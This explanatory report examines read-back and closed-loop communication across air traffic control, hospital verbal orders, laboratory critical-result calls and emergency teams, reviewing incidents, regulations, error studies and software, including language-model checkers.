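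The investigators considered it somewhat likely that the controller blamed the overlap for the unclear words and assumed that the pilot had correctly read back her clear instruction. Japanese rules already required controllers to say "read back hold short instructions" when a pilot's reply to a hold-short instruction was unclear, and "roger" was not an acceptable answer. But controllers can follow this rule only if they notice that the reply was unclear.

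Her transmission may also have caused the original misunderstanding. She had stressed the words "hold short", and because she was not wearing the headset properly, her breath hit the microphone and made a popping noise on those words. The investigators could not determine how the words had sounded in the cockpit because the voice recorder had overwritten the conversation.

The three pilots did not act as independent checks because they all heard the same noisy transmission. The pilot working the radio then told the others "line up", which reinforced what they thought they had heard. The captain and the first officer later mentioned that the tower had not corrected the read-back. They had relied on the controller to object if the read-back was wrong, while she was relying on the pilots to repeat her words accurately.

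An omission can be even harder to notice than a wrong word because the controller hears nothing incorrect. *Goa Airport Near-Miss* (Gajara, 2026) reports Indian investigators' findings on an incident at Dabolim airport on 3 April 2026. A ground controller told an Air India Express crew to "Taxi via N2, hold at holding point Runway 08". The trainee co-pilot read back "Taxi via N2 Runway 08", and the controller did not ask for the missing words.

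The captain believed the crew had permission to enter the runway, and the Boeing 737, with 171 passengers, taxied into the path of a navy fighter taking off. The fighter pilot lifted off early and flew over it. The crew had heard earlier that they should "expect a backtrack", meaning they would probably have to taxi along the runway before departure. This advice was accurate, but it described a later step as if it were coming next, and a crew expecting to enter the runway could easily overlook an instruction to wait.

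### Sending instructions as text

Controllers can avoid mishearing by sending an instruction as text. Controller-pilot data link displays the message in the cockpit, and the pilot acknowledges it electronically instead of reading it back. Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* that such messages are immune to read-back and hear-back errors. Accents and fast speech no longer matter, and the message goes only to the intended aircraft's address, so another crew cannot accept it by mistake. Pilots can reread it later, and in some aircraft they can load the new value directly into the equipment, which prevents some dialling errors.

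Sending instructions as text also frees the radio for other messages. In ten hours of recordings from Kansas City in June 2016, frequency and altitude changes made up 46% of controllers' transmissions, and Lennertz and colleagues expected that data link could carry both. Nearly 2% of all transmissions were blocked or overlapped by another, the same kind of interference that obscured the warning at Tenerife.

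The errors that remain with data link are the ones that read-back also handles badly. A controller can send the wrong clearance or choose the wrong aircraft, and a pilot can misread the text. Lennertz and colleagues cite an analysis of reports from Kansas City about aircraft that had lost radio contact. Controllers had given the wrong frequency in 14% of cases, and pilots had made a mistake such as misdialling in 13%. Data link would probably prevent many of the pilots' mistakes, but it would not correct a wrong frequency sent by a controller.

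Data link improves the delivery of an instruction's words but gives the controller less evidence of how the pilot understood them. A pilot who overlooks the last two words of "climb to FL350 after RIVER" (climb to about 35,000 feet, but only after passing a point called RIVER) can acknowledge the message in the same way as one who has read it carefully. Over the radio, the pilot would have had to read the instruction back, and the controller might have heard that the condition was missing.

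### Software that checks read-backs

For instructions still given by radio, several groups have built software to compare the pilot's reply with the controller's message. Chen and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, tested theirs on the 220 hold-short instructions from Kennedy. It flagged 19 of the 21 incomplete read-backs but also 18 of the 199 complete ones, so almost half of its alarms were false. The main difficulty was transcribing the pilots' speech, as even the best version of the speech recogniser got 32% of their words wrong, compared with 15% of the controllers'.

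False alarms are hard to avoid because wrong read-backs are rare. Helmke and colleagues illustrate this with a program that classifies 85% of exchanges correctly. If 20 in every 1,000 exchanges contain an error, the program catches 17 of them but also flags 147 of the 980 correct exchanges. About nine in ten of its alarms are therefore false.

The same effect makes staged tests look better than they are. On the Icelandic recordings, two-thirds of the alarms were false. In a separate trial, six controllers acted out exchanges in which two-thirds of the read-backs contained a deliberate error, and only 13% of the alarms were false. Yet the software did worse on correct read-backs in the trial, raising false alarms on 24% of them, compared with about 7% on the recordings.

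| Test | Errors caught | Correct read-backs that set off an alarm | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, hold-short instructions (Chen and colleagues) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 18 of 199 (9%) | 49% |
| Iceland, real traffic (Helmke and colleagues) | 71 of 87 (82%) | 145 of about 2,110 (7%) | 67% |
| Iceland, staged exchanges (Helmke and colleagues) | 42 of 51 (82%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 13% |

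Better speech recognition alone would not have solved the Icelandic problem. When Helmke and colleagues gave their software perfect transcripts, 58% of its alarms were still false. When people also marked up the meaning of each transcript by hand, the figure fell to 18%, and the software caught 84 of the 87 errors. Most of the false alarms with perfect transcripts therefore came from the software misinterpreting correctly transcribed words.

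Large language models may be better at interpreting read-backs. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined one with a smaller classifier and tested the system on 1,140 written exchanges based on real Chinese radio traffic. The system classified each reply as correct, wrong, incomplete, non-standard or not a read-back, and was right 91% of the time, compared with about 26% for simple text-matching rules. A faster version was right 88% of the time and took an average of 3.17 seconds per exchange, which might be quick enough to warn a controller before the aircraft has fully responded.

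The evidence does not yet show that this system would work in a control room. Deng and colleagues created the faulty read-backs by altering correct ones, and they tested the system on transcripts made by people. Nearly half of the test exchanges contained a fault, far more than in real traffic, and they did not report a separate false-alarm rate. If the system flagged 9% of correct read-backs as faulty in traffic where 2% were wrong, more than four in five of its alarms would be false.

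Deng and colleagues also report that the system produced the right correction for 488 of 505 faulty read-backs, or 97%. That count includes 284 wrong read-backs, but the test set contained only 268, so the 97% may not be accurate.

Accuracy scores also treat a harmless slip and a wrong altitude alike. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious different errors would be, and used the answers to weight each part of an instruction. Their score for how well a model has understood an instruction is approximately

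score = 0.00001^m

where m is the weighted share of the required information that the model got wrong. The score falls steeply as m rises, so several correct minor details cannot make up for one serious error. In one example, a model confused Singapore's ground controller with its tower controller. An ordinary weighted average gave it 0.92, and the new score was 0.39. In another, a model mistook flight level 240 for 250, and its score fell from 0.68 to 0.02. The stricter score also agreed better with controllers' own judgements of which answers were acceptable.

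Chang and colleagues gave language models 1,000 constructed read-backs and asked how dangerous each one was. Without special training, GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, underestimated the danger in 46% of them. Qwen-Plus did so in only 5%, although the two models had scored almost the same at understanding instructions. After training on similar examples, three small models underestimated the danger in between 6% and 8%.

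A low rate of underestimating danger is not enough by itself, since a model could achieve it by calling everything dangerous. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B underestimated the danger in 3% of cases but chose the right level in only 24%. Models also had particular trouble with missing conditions, such as a read-back that omits "after RIVER". These errors are difficult for controllers too, because everything the pilot does say is correct.

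### Does read-back prevent accidents?

No controlled study appears to have compared accident rates with and without read-back. As with crew resource management, accidents are too rare for an easy comparison. Read-back is also nearly universal, and few regulators would let some controllers abandon it for an experiment. Comparing countries with different rules would not isolate the effect of read-back, because their airports, equipment and training also differ.

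The abstract of Deng and colleagues' paper links read-back problems to about 80% of aviation incidents, but its introduction gives the same figure for miscommunication of every kind, as either a cause or a circumstance. This widely repeated statistic can make the evidence seem stronger than it is, because many of those incidents may have involved problems that no read-back could have exposed.

The tape studies provide more direct evidence, though only of an intermediate step. In Cardosi's sample, controllers corrected 24 wrong read-backs. Some of those pilots had probably misspoken and would have done the right thing anyway. Others would have noticed their mistake later, and most of the rest would not have encountered another aircraft.

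Chen and colleagues estimated that one in every 163,000 uncorrected read-back errors at American airports leads to a runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorisation. They attributed 129 incursions over six years to these hear-back errors, and assumed about 500 towers with two frequencies each and one wrong read-back per frequency per hour. The published result requires that hourly rate to hold day and night, all year. Traffic usually falls at night, so the estimate probably overstates the number of errors and understates the risk of each one. Even if the true risk were ten times higher, a controller could miss thousands of wrong read-backs without one leading to an incursion.

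## Reading back medication orders and test results in hospitals

Hospital staff read back two kinds of spoken message, verbal orders and critical test results. A verbal order is a prescriber's instruction, by telephone or in person, to give a drug or other treatment. A critical test result is a finding so abnormal that the patient may need urgent treatment. Laboratories commonly telephone these results to the ward, with the laboratory worker as the sender and the doctor or nurse who answers as the receiver.

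A wrong number in a medication order or test result can quickly lead to the wrong treatment. *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2006) describes a patient who received 10 units of insulin after someone reported the patient's blood sugar aloud as 353 when it was actually 85.

### The American rule and its deletion in 2026

In the early 2000s the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, made read-back one of its National Patient Safety Goals. Anyone who received a verbal order or test result had to write it down or type it into a computer, read it back, and get confirmation from the person who gave it. By 2017 the goal had become an ordinary accreditation standard. NursingCenter's *Verbal Order Errors Continue* (2017) says the standard requires staff to read the order back and "not repeat" it.

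The Joint Commission deleted that standard effective 1 January 2026. According to a note in its *Prepublication Standards* (2025), it either replaced the requirement with a more direct one or moved it to the guidance for inspectors. The same note appears beside hundreds of other deletions, so it doesn't show which happened to read-back. The deletion was part of a broad rewrite to match federal regulations more closely, which eliminated 48% of hospital requirements, according to Joint Commission (2025).

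Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) lists three requirements on verbal orders in the 2026 manual. Hospitals must keep verbal medication orders to a minimum, let only authorised staff accept and record them, and have the prescriber date, time and authenticate every order, but none of these requirements mentions read-back. The new goal for critical results, in Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), covers who reports to whom and how fast, and does not include a read-back step either. The Joint Commission nevertheless told hospitals that its expectations had not changed.

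Federal inspectors still look for read-back of orders. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the conditions that hospitals must meet to receive payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Under its inspection procedure *A 0457*, inspectors check whether a hospital's policy on verbal orders includes a "read back and verify" process. CMS revised its hospital manual in March 2026, and *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) does not list that procedure among the changes. American hospitals therefore still have a strong reason to require read-back of orders, but this check does not cover test results.

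### Writing the order down before reading it back

The most detailed American advice comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, last revised in 2015, sets out a procedure with three steps:

1. The receiver writes down the complete order, including the patient's name and the drug, dose, route and frequency.
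2. The receiver reads the order back from what they have written.
3. The prescriber confirms the order or corrects it.

Staff should settle any doubts before they prepare the drug. The prescriber later signs the written order.

Reading an order back from the written note checks what the nurse wrote as well as what they heard. A nurse can hear "fifteen", repeat "fifteen" a second later and still write 50. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory recommends writing the order directly into the patient's chart. If a nurse reads the order back from scrap paper and copies it into the chart afterwards, the read-back does not check the copy.

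In one case from the advisory, a doctor telephoned an order for 15 mg of hydralazine, a drug that lowers blood pressure, and the nurse understood 50 mg. The patient's heart raced and their blood pressure fell sharply. NCC MERP recommends saying such a dose twice, as "fifteen milligrams" and then "one five milligrams", because "one five" and "five zero" sound less alike than "fifteen" and "fifty". The table shows what the doctor would hear after each of four errors if the nurse repeated the number from memory and if the nurse read the note digit by digit.

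| Error | Repeating from memory | Reading the note digit by digit |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse hears "fifty" and writes 50 | "Fifty", which the doctor may hear as "fifteen" | "Five zero", which is clearly wrong |
| The nurse hears "fifteen" but writes 50 | "Fifteen", which sounds correct | "Five zero", which is clearly wrong |
| The doctor means 15 but says "fifty" | "Fifty", which matches the doctor's words | "Five zero", which also matches |
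| The nurse writes 15 but draws up 50 mg | "Fifteen", which is correct | "One five", which is correct |

The separate digits are the main reason the error in the first row is caught, and the written note is the reason the error in the second row is caught. Neither method reliably catches the last two errors.

A nurse who writes a note can lose the benefit by reading it back carelessly. In another Pennsylvania case, a patient told a doctor that she took "five 30 mg" tablets of phenobarbital, a sedative, at bedtime. The doctor wrote an order for 530 mg. If the doctor had read that back as "five thirty," it would have sounded right to the patient, but "five hundred and thirty milligrams" would probably have surprised her. A pharmacist questioned the order, and the doctor changed it to 150 mg.

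Drug names need similar care. A nurse in Pennsylvania mistook an order for clonidine, which lowers blood pressure, for Klonopin, which treats seizures and panic attacks. Spelling the name would have exposed the error at the first letter. Stating the drug's purpose also helps, because most drugs with similar names treat different conditions.

An exact read-back can miss a misunderstood abbreviation. Patient Safety Solutions' *Verbal Orders* (2012) cites a case called "40 of K", in which staff confused vitamin K with potassium, whose chemical symbol is K. A nurse who wrote "40 of K" and read it back exactly would not have exposed the confusion. NursingCenter therefore advises receivers to write out and read back what an abbreviation means.

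NCC MERP allows staff to repeat an order without first writing it down in emergencies and in sterile settings such as an operating theatre, where writing may be impractical or unsafe. The prescriber must still confirm the repetition. NCC MERP rules out verbal orders for cancer chemotherapy because a small dosing error can be very dangerous and the treatment is not an emergency measure.

The harm from skipping read-back can grow as an order passes from person to person. The Pennsylvania advisory describes a premature baby whose doctor ordered two antibiotics in one spoken order, 200 mg of ampicillin and 5 mg of gentamicin. The nurse understood the gentamicin dose as 500 mg. The pharmacy was closed, so a supervisor fetched seven adult-strength vials from a cabinet. One nurse drew up the contents and another injected them. The ambulance crew who came to transfer the baby discovered the error.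 The baby's kidneys continued to work normally.

Several people handled that dose, but everyone after the first nurse worked from the same wrong number. Only the doctor knew the original order, so reading it back to the doctor was the most direct way to catch the mistake. Someone else could still have noticed that seven adult vials was an absurd amount for a newborn.

### What 822 laboratory calls showed

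The best-known hospital study of read-back, *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004), tested a programme at three health care organisations in which laboratory staff asked the person taking a critical test result to repeat it. The staff detected and corrected 29 errors in 822 calls, a rate of 3.5%.

Calls to physicians had the highest error rate, with six errors in 95 calls, or 6.3%, though the abstract gives 5%. The other 727 calls had 23 errors, or 3.2%. With only six errors, the true rate for physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 13%, so the study is weak evidence that doctors listen less carefully than other staff.

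Asking for the read-back and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call. Over 822 calls, that adds up to just under three hours, or about six minutes for each error corrected. Read-backs are worth the time if even a small share of the errors would have led to the wrong treatment.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened to the 29 errors without read-back. Some receivers may have written the result correctly and only misspoken when they repeated it. Others might have looked the result up on a computer before treating the patient, or realised that the number made no sense. Barenfanger and colleagues concluded that read-back has the "potential to reduce the risk of medical errors", and their evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

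The 3.5% also leaves out errors that the laboratory staff missed. If nine in ten misunderstandings showed in the read-back and the staff noticed seven in ten of those, as in the earlier worked example, receivers would have misunderstood about 5.6% of the results, and about 2% of the results would have stayed wrong. Measuring the actual rates would require someone else to check the calls, as researchers did with air traffic recordings.

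A small study at Cincinnati Children's Hospital compared orders with and without read-back. On ward rounds, a senior doctor gave orders aloud and a more junior doctor, the resident, entered them into a computer. According to the Pennsylvania advisory, 9.1% of 70 consecutive orders contained an error. Most were wrong doses that would not have affected safety, but in two cases the resident ordered the wrong drug. The residents then began reading each order back from the computer before leaving the patient's room, and the next 75 orders contained no errors.

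A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although zero errors in 75 orders is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%. Another change may have contributed. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the junior doctors had previously entered orders some time after discussing them, and began entering them in the patient's room when read-back was introduced. Entering an order while it is fresh would prevent some errors on its own. According to the Pennsylvania account, they used a bedside terminal from the start, in which case more of the drop would be due to read-back.

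### How often staff read back

Read-back is much more common in laboratory calls than for verbal orders. *Critical insights*, a paper on one laboratory's critical results, cites a study of 121 institutions in which 96% of calls included a read-back. For verbal orders, NursingCenter reports that some practitioners read back less than half the time and others almost never. One likely reason is that a laboratory worker can refuse to hang up until the receiver has repeated the result, while a nurse taking a verbal order has to hold up the doctor to read it back.

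*Compliance with verbal orders standards poor* reports that official inspections in the first half of 2008 found 40% of hospitals fell short of the Joint Commission's standard on accepting and transcribing verbal orders. That standard covered more than read-back, so some of those hospitals may have been reading orders back correctly.

Many laboratories outside the United States do not require the recipient of a critical result to read it back. *Critical values notification*, a survey of Nigerian laboratories in late 2015, found that only nine of the 38 that telephoned critical results did so.

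Hospitals' written policies also vary widely, with some contradictions within individual hospitals, according to Patient Safety Solutions' summary of a 2012 review by Wakefield and colleagues. About 64% of academic medical centres had a way to verify who was giving a telephone order, compared with around 10% of smaller and community hospitals.

Read-back cannot make up for a missing identity check. In one case, a teenager who worked at a hospital answered pages meant for doctors and gave orders for six patients. The orders were medically appropriate, so staff did not catch them right away. If a nurse had read them back, the impostor would have confirmed them.

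A genuine prescriber may also deny an order later. In *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, an interview study, a nurse described a doctor who did not want to admit having given a verbal order after the patient's blood pressure dropped. Some nurses in the study said they no longer accepted verbal orders. Read-back gives nurses little protection in such a dispute because the written note records only the nurse's version of the conversation.

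Reaching the right doctor is often the harder problem with critical results. In *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure*, Harris, Leech and colleagues counted a failure when the appropriate doctor had not successfully read the result back within five minutes. This happened in 49.5% of 301 cases when the laboratory first called the doctor who had admitted the patient. After the hospital had the laboratory first call the doctor who had most recently written in the patient's record, the failure rate fell to 31.3% of 201 cases.

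The share of failures at 30 minutes did not change significantly, so the new procedure mainly sped up calls that would have succeeded anyway. These failures are compatible with the 96% figure because it covers only calls in which the laboratory reached somebody.

### Are verbal orders more dangerous than written ones?

A 1994 study by West and colleagues compared error rates in children's medication orders by how the prescriber had sent them. According to Patient Safety Solutions, verbal orders contained fewer errors than written or computerised ones, though they became more error-prone as they grew more complex. Most safety advice assumes that verbal orders contain more errors.

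This result is plausible because a nurse on the telephone does not have to decipher handwriting or guess whether a fax has lost a decimal point, and can ask questions immediately. But doctors also tend to give simpler orders by voice, which would make verbal orders look safer even if speaking were the riskier method. A fair comparison would need orders of similar complexity.

*Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, a later study of an intensive care unit with electronic ordering, reports that 37 of the 58 errors in giving drugs, or nearly two-thirds, involved verbal orders. This seems to contradict West, but it shows that verbal orders were riskier only if they accounted for a smaller share of the doses. Doctors in intensive care also give many verbal orders in emergencies, when staff make more mistakes of every kind.

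Misunderstood telephone calls appear to cause only a small share of recorded errors. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of 11,540 errors, attributed 67 of them (0.6%) to poor telephone communication. Staff had misread or not read a medication order in 3,726 cases (32.3%).

The audit probably undercounts mishearing. A nurse who mishears a dose writes down the wrong number and then gives that dose, so the chart shows a nurse correctly following an order. Misreading a written order leaves a visible mismatch between the order and the dose given. A hospital that takes few telephone orders will also record few errors from them, even if each one is risky.

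Prescribers also make mistakes that a correct read-back would repeat. *Telemedicine vs Telephone Consultations and Medication Prescribing Errors Among Referring Physicians*, a randomised trial, found physician errors in 124 of 2,414 medication orders (5.1%). About three-quarters of the errors were wrong doses. The error rate was almost identical whether the physicians had consulted a specialist by telephone or by video. The pharmacists who reviewed the orders agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so the exact figure is uncertain.

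Few studies have tried to determine whether read-back protects patients. Patient Safety Solutions found "almost no literature" on errors from verbal orders beyond individual cases. Barenfanger and the Cincinnati doctors counted errors in messages and orders but did not measure harm to patients. The case for read-back in hospitals rests mainly on its low cost and the errors staff have heard and corrected.

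### Replacing verbal orders with electronic entry

A prescriber who types an order directly into the hospital's computer removes the chance that someone will mishear it. NCC MERP considers electronic records the safest way to send an order to a pharmacy, partly because the software can catch mistakes in the order itself by warning the prescriber about allergies, interactions and excessive doses.

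In one of the Pennsylvania cases, a doctor gave a verbal order for Zosyn, a penicillin-related antibiotic, for a patient with a documented penicillin allergy. Neither the doctor nor the nurse realised the drug was unsuitable. The pharmacy had closed for the night, so no pharmacist saw the order, and the patient received two doses but had no reaction. The nurse could have read the order back accurately without either of them noticing the problem, but an allergy warning could have stopped the order.

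Electronic entry creates its own errors. A doctor working remotely can open the wrong patient's record, with nobody on the phone to question the order. In Cincinnati, a resident entered the orders electronically but could still mishear them, because the senior doctor gave them aloud. Reading the order back from the screen remains useful whenever someone enters it on another person's behalf.

Hospitals are unlikely to eliminate verbal orders, because computer systems fail and a doctor in the middle of a sterile procedure cannot type. According to the American Medical Association's guide *Are verbal orders prohibited*, there appears to be no federal ban on verbal orders, although CMS discourages them for medication.

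Laboratories can also send critical results electronically. *National survey on current situation of critical value reporting in 973 laboratories* found that more than half of the Chinese laboratories surveyed used computer systems for this, but the telephone with read-back was still the most common method. Earlier studies cited in the survey suggested that digital reporting was faster and more accurate. But a result can sit unread on a screen, so the survey recommends that hospitals confirm and document that a responsible staff member has received it.

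## Repeating instructions aloud in emergency and surgical teams

A laboratory worker who telephones a ward speaks to one person, who knows that the caller expects an answer. A hospital trauma team, which treats badly injured patients as they arrive, often has 7 to 12 members (Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues, 2024, *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*). If the leader tells the whole team to give a painkiller, each nurse may assume that another will do it, or two nurses may each give a dose. Closed-loop communication in a team therefore also has to establish who the receiver is, and it often ends with a report that the task is done.

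### Names and completion reports

The leader's call-out might be "Sam, give 50 micrograms of fentanyl IV", meaning into a vein. Sam answers "50 micrograms of fentanyl IV", a read-back that hospital teams call a check-back, and the leader says "correct". After giving the drug, Sam says "50 micrograms of fentanyl given", and the leader acknowledges that too.

Researchers disagree about when the loop is closed. Härgestam, Lindkvist and colleagues (2013), in *Communication in interdisciplinary teams*, consider it closed once the leader confirms the check-back. Lopez de Alda, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *A Blindfolded Pediatric Trauma Simulation and Its Effect on Communication*, also require a report that the task is complete and an acknowledgement of that report.

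Addressing an order to someone by name makes clear who should carry it out, though it doesn't prevent mishearing. Bhangu, Notario and colleagues (2022) watched recordings of 55 trauma cases in Toronto for *Closed loop communication in the trauma bay* and found that teams often left the loop open when the speaker hadn't addressed anyone in particular. Härgestam and colleagues cite earlier research in which staff were more likely to carry out an order directed at a person than one called out "in the air".

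The completion report catches some errors that an ordinary read-back misses, where someone understands an instruction but carries it out wrongly or forgets it. It works best if it includes the details. If Sam says "Fentanyl given," the leader knows that Sam has acted, but "500 micrograms given" would reveal a tenfold overdose in time to treat it. If Sam misread the syringe and believes the dose was 50 micrograms, the report will be wrong too.

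In a team, other people can also hear the order and object to it. *Human factors in resuscitation* describes a simulated emergency with a child in which nine of 125 drug orders had the wrong dose. The team caught five before anyone gave the drug. When someone repeats an order aloud in a check-back, the rest of the team has a second chance to notice a mistake in it.

Many emergency orders are incomplete. At one American hospital, a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood after an incomplete spoken order, a mistake that can endanger a later pregnancy. Ryan, Williams and colleagues then had an observer record 186 orders there (*Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, 2025). Only 14% of the drug orders included the drug, dose and route. Leaders most often left out the route, perhaps because everyone assumed the drug would go into a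 vein. None of the 21 blood orders included both the product and the blood type, and 11 included neither.

In an emergency, the most useful check-back often contains more detail than the order. If a nurse hears "hang a unit of blood" and repeats it exactly, the loop is closed, but the leader still doesn't know which blood the nurse will hang. If the nurse says "Hanging a unit of O-positive whole blood" instead, the leader can correct the choice if it is wrong.

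### How rarely teams close the loop

Härgestam and colleagues recorded 16 six-person teams in northern Sweden treating a mannequin programmed to behave like a severely injured patient. In sessions designed to last 15 minutes, the teams made 319 call-outs and closed the loop on 45 (14%). All participants had been asked beforehand to watch a video that stressed closed-loop communication. About three-quarters had already done trauma team training, but they closed no more loops than the others. People who had taken at least two structured trauma courses closed about three times as many loops as those who had taken none.

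Other studies found higher rates. *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues, 2017) reviewed videos of 89 real cases involving injured children. AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, summarises a study of 60 emergency teams at work.

| Study | Setting | Share of loops closed |
|---|---|---|
| Härgestam and colleagues | Simulated trauma | 14% of 319 call-outs |
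| El-Shafy and colleagues | Real trauma, children | 26% of 387 orders |
| AHRQ PSNet's summary | Real emergency care | 45% of call-outs |
| Ryan and colleagues | Real trauma, adults | 74% of 151 drug orders |

Much of the spread probably comes from what the researchers counted. Ryan and colleagues counted any order that someone repeated aloud, whereas Härgestam and colleagues also required the leader's confirmation, which teams often skip. Drug orders also seem to get more check-backs than other tasks, according to earlier studies that Fornander and colleagues cite.

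Fornander and colleagues coded everything the staff said in four real and four simulated trauma cases at a Swedish hospital, about 4,200 utterances. Closed loops accounted for 3.6% of utterances in the real cases and 7.7% in the simulations. The gap was wider for utterances about tasks (2.0% and 9.6%). The simulated patients may have needed more urgent treatment, or the staff may have used the approved technique because they expected someone to assess them. Either way, training may overstate how often a team uses closed loops with real patients.

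Confirmations were among the staff's most common kinds of utterance, but most were a bare "yes" or "OK", which is weak evidence of understanding. Fornander and colleagues suggest that staff may give up precision to keep the amount of talk manageable. They also point out that people in the same room can use gestures and other non-verbal signals. Unlike an air traffic controller, who can't see the pilot, a team leader can see a nurse pick up a syringe, but probably can't see how much is in it.

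### Accuracy, speed and harm

The best evidence that read-back improves information transfer comes from *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd, Cumin and colleagues, 2014). At the start of 88 simulations, the researchers gave nurses and anaesthetic assistants facts about a patient. A crisis then forced the staff to call an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. Using videos of the simulations, the researchers noted each mention of a fact and whether the anaesthetist read it back, gave some other spoken reply or said nothing. They then compared these responses with what the anaesthetist knew.

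Anaesthetists were 8.27 times more likely to know a fact they had read back, and 3.16 times more likely to know one they had answered in another way, than a fact they had not answered. These figures are probably odds ratios, because a probability above about 12% cannot rise eightfold. If anaesthetists knew 40% of the facts they didn't answer, for example, the ratios would mean that they knew about 68% of those they answered in another way and 85% of those they read back.

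The anaesthetists chose what to read back, so they may have repeated the facts that struck them as important, which they would have remembered anyway. Saying a fact aloud could also help the speaker remember it, even if they had heard it correctly. This would be a benefit of read-back, but a different one from catching errors.

El-Shafy and colleagues found that orders took an average of 3.85 minutes to complete, and reported that staff completed closed-loop orders "3.6 times sooner" than the rest. The figure is a hazard ratio, which means that at any given moment an unfinished closed-loop order was 3.6 times as likely to be completed as an unfinished open one. The time saved could be larger or smaller than "3.6 times sooner" suggests. Nobody chose at random which orders would be closed-loop, so leaders may have closed the loop mainly on urgent orders, or on those that a nurse was free to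 carry out at once.

Neither study measured harm to patients. El-Shafy and colleagues write that closed-loop communication prevents medical errors, but they report results on how quickly staff finished tasks. Faster treatment and better-informed doctors ought to help patients, though a team can carry out a wrong order quickly.

### Training leaders with a blindfold

A leader who cannot see has to ask what is happening and wait for an answer. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* (Walesby, Stanzani and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 40 staff at a British veterinary hospital. The staff practised reviving a model dog in ten groups of four, and each group completed four scenarios. The leaders of six randomly chosen groups wore a blindfold during the third scenario. A reviewer who didn't know which groups these were counted the closed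 loops in the second and fourth scenarios.

Before the blindfold, the two sets of groups closed similar numbers of loops, with medians of 5.5 and 5. Afterwards, the blindfolded groups closed a median of 9.5 and the others 6.5, a statistically significant difference. The teams did not differ significantly in how soon they began chest compressions or gave the first breath. These times were poor measures of communication, however, because team members often started those tasks without waiting for an order. With ten groups, the trial could also have missed a modest effect. It followed the teams only through the next scenario, so it did not test whether the habit lasts.

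Many loops broke at the last step, when the leader should have confirmed the receiver's answer. In the second scenario, receivers answered in 129 exchanges across the ten groups, but leaders confirmed the answer in only 50 of them. Before the training, 30 of the 33 people who answered a questionnaire said they knew what closed-loop communication was, but only four could name its three parts.

Lopez de Alda and colleagues ran a similar trial with 28 doctors in training, who led a simulated case of a badly injured child. Sessions with blindfolded leaders had a median of 21 instances of communication, compared with 17 for the others. Blindfolding clearly increased the number of closed loops for only one task, attaching the monitors. Teams there most often missed the completion report and its acknowledgement. They were least likely to close the loop when they called for a massive transfusion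 or sent the patient to the operating theatre, two of the most consequential orders in the scenario.

### Objections from surgical staff

Prabhakar, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Introducing standardized "readbacks" to improve patient safety in surgery*, surveyed 180 surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians at a public hospital in Denver, and 92 replied. About 84% agreed that read-back would significantly reduce communication errors. Their doubts were about fitting it into an operation, most often because of time, which 62% considered a significant barrier.

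Prabhakar and colleagues reply that better communication can save time, citing research in which briefings before surgery were associated with 31% fewer unexpected delays. But those briefings are planned conversations, so the finding provides little evidence about repeating instructions during an operation. The 12.8 seconds that laboratory staff needed per call is a more direct estimate of the time required. Teams can spare that time for a few drug orders, but not for every request to pass an instrument.

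Surgical teams therefore have to decide what deserves a read-back, and many respondents found this difficult. Prabhakar and colleagues suggested four uses, including handovers and counting instruments, but at least 80% of respondents supported each one, so the responses do little to narrow the choice. Aviation solved the problem with a fixed list of critical items. A surgical list could start with drugs, doses, blood products and instrument counts, where a small error can do serious harm and the sender can easily compare the read-back with the original message. Prabhakar and colleagues also recommend standard phrases.

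About 48% of respondents expected some of the surgical team to be reluctant. Prabhakar and colleagues quote the surgeon Eddie Hoover, who wrote in an editorial that "Getting surgeons to readback orders and instructions will age you 10 years". Nurses strongly agreed that they would attend a short training course, while doctors in training were neutral. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend visible support from hospital leaders and courses designed for doctors in training. The leader's manner may also matter. In the Swedish simulations, team members closed more loops under leaders who discussed and negotiated than under leaders who mostly gave orders and instructions.

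Noise is a serious barrier in emergency rooms, though it was not among the barriers in the survey. The observer in Ryan and colleagues' study stood within five feet of the leader and still could not make out 22% of the drug orders. Bhangu and colleagues sometimes couldn't tell from their recordings whether a team member had silently accepted a message or never heard it.

Noise can drown out a check-back too, but it is also a good reason to require one. If the leader has named Sam and expects an answer, silence is a signal to repeat the order, whereas silence seems normal after an order to the whole room that no one was expected to answer. Ryan and colleagues suggest controlling noise, encouraging staff to query unclear orders and using simulations to show doctors how audible they are.

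### The loop or the organisation around it?

Most of the speed difference that El-Shafy and colleagues measured must come from something other than correcting misheard orders. Even if staff misheard one open-loop order in ten, correcting those would not speed up the other nine. Other possible explanations include giving the task to a particular person, getting that person's full attention, or closing the loop on orders that staff would have carried out quickly anyway. Leaders directed only a third of the orders in the study at a particular person, so naming someone could have helped with the other two-thirds.

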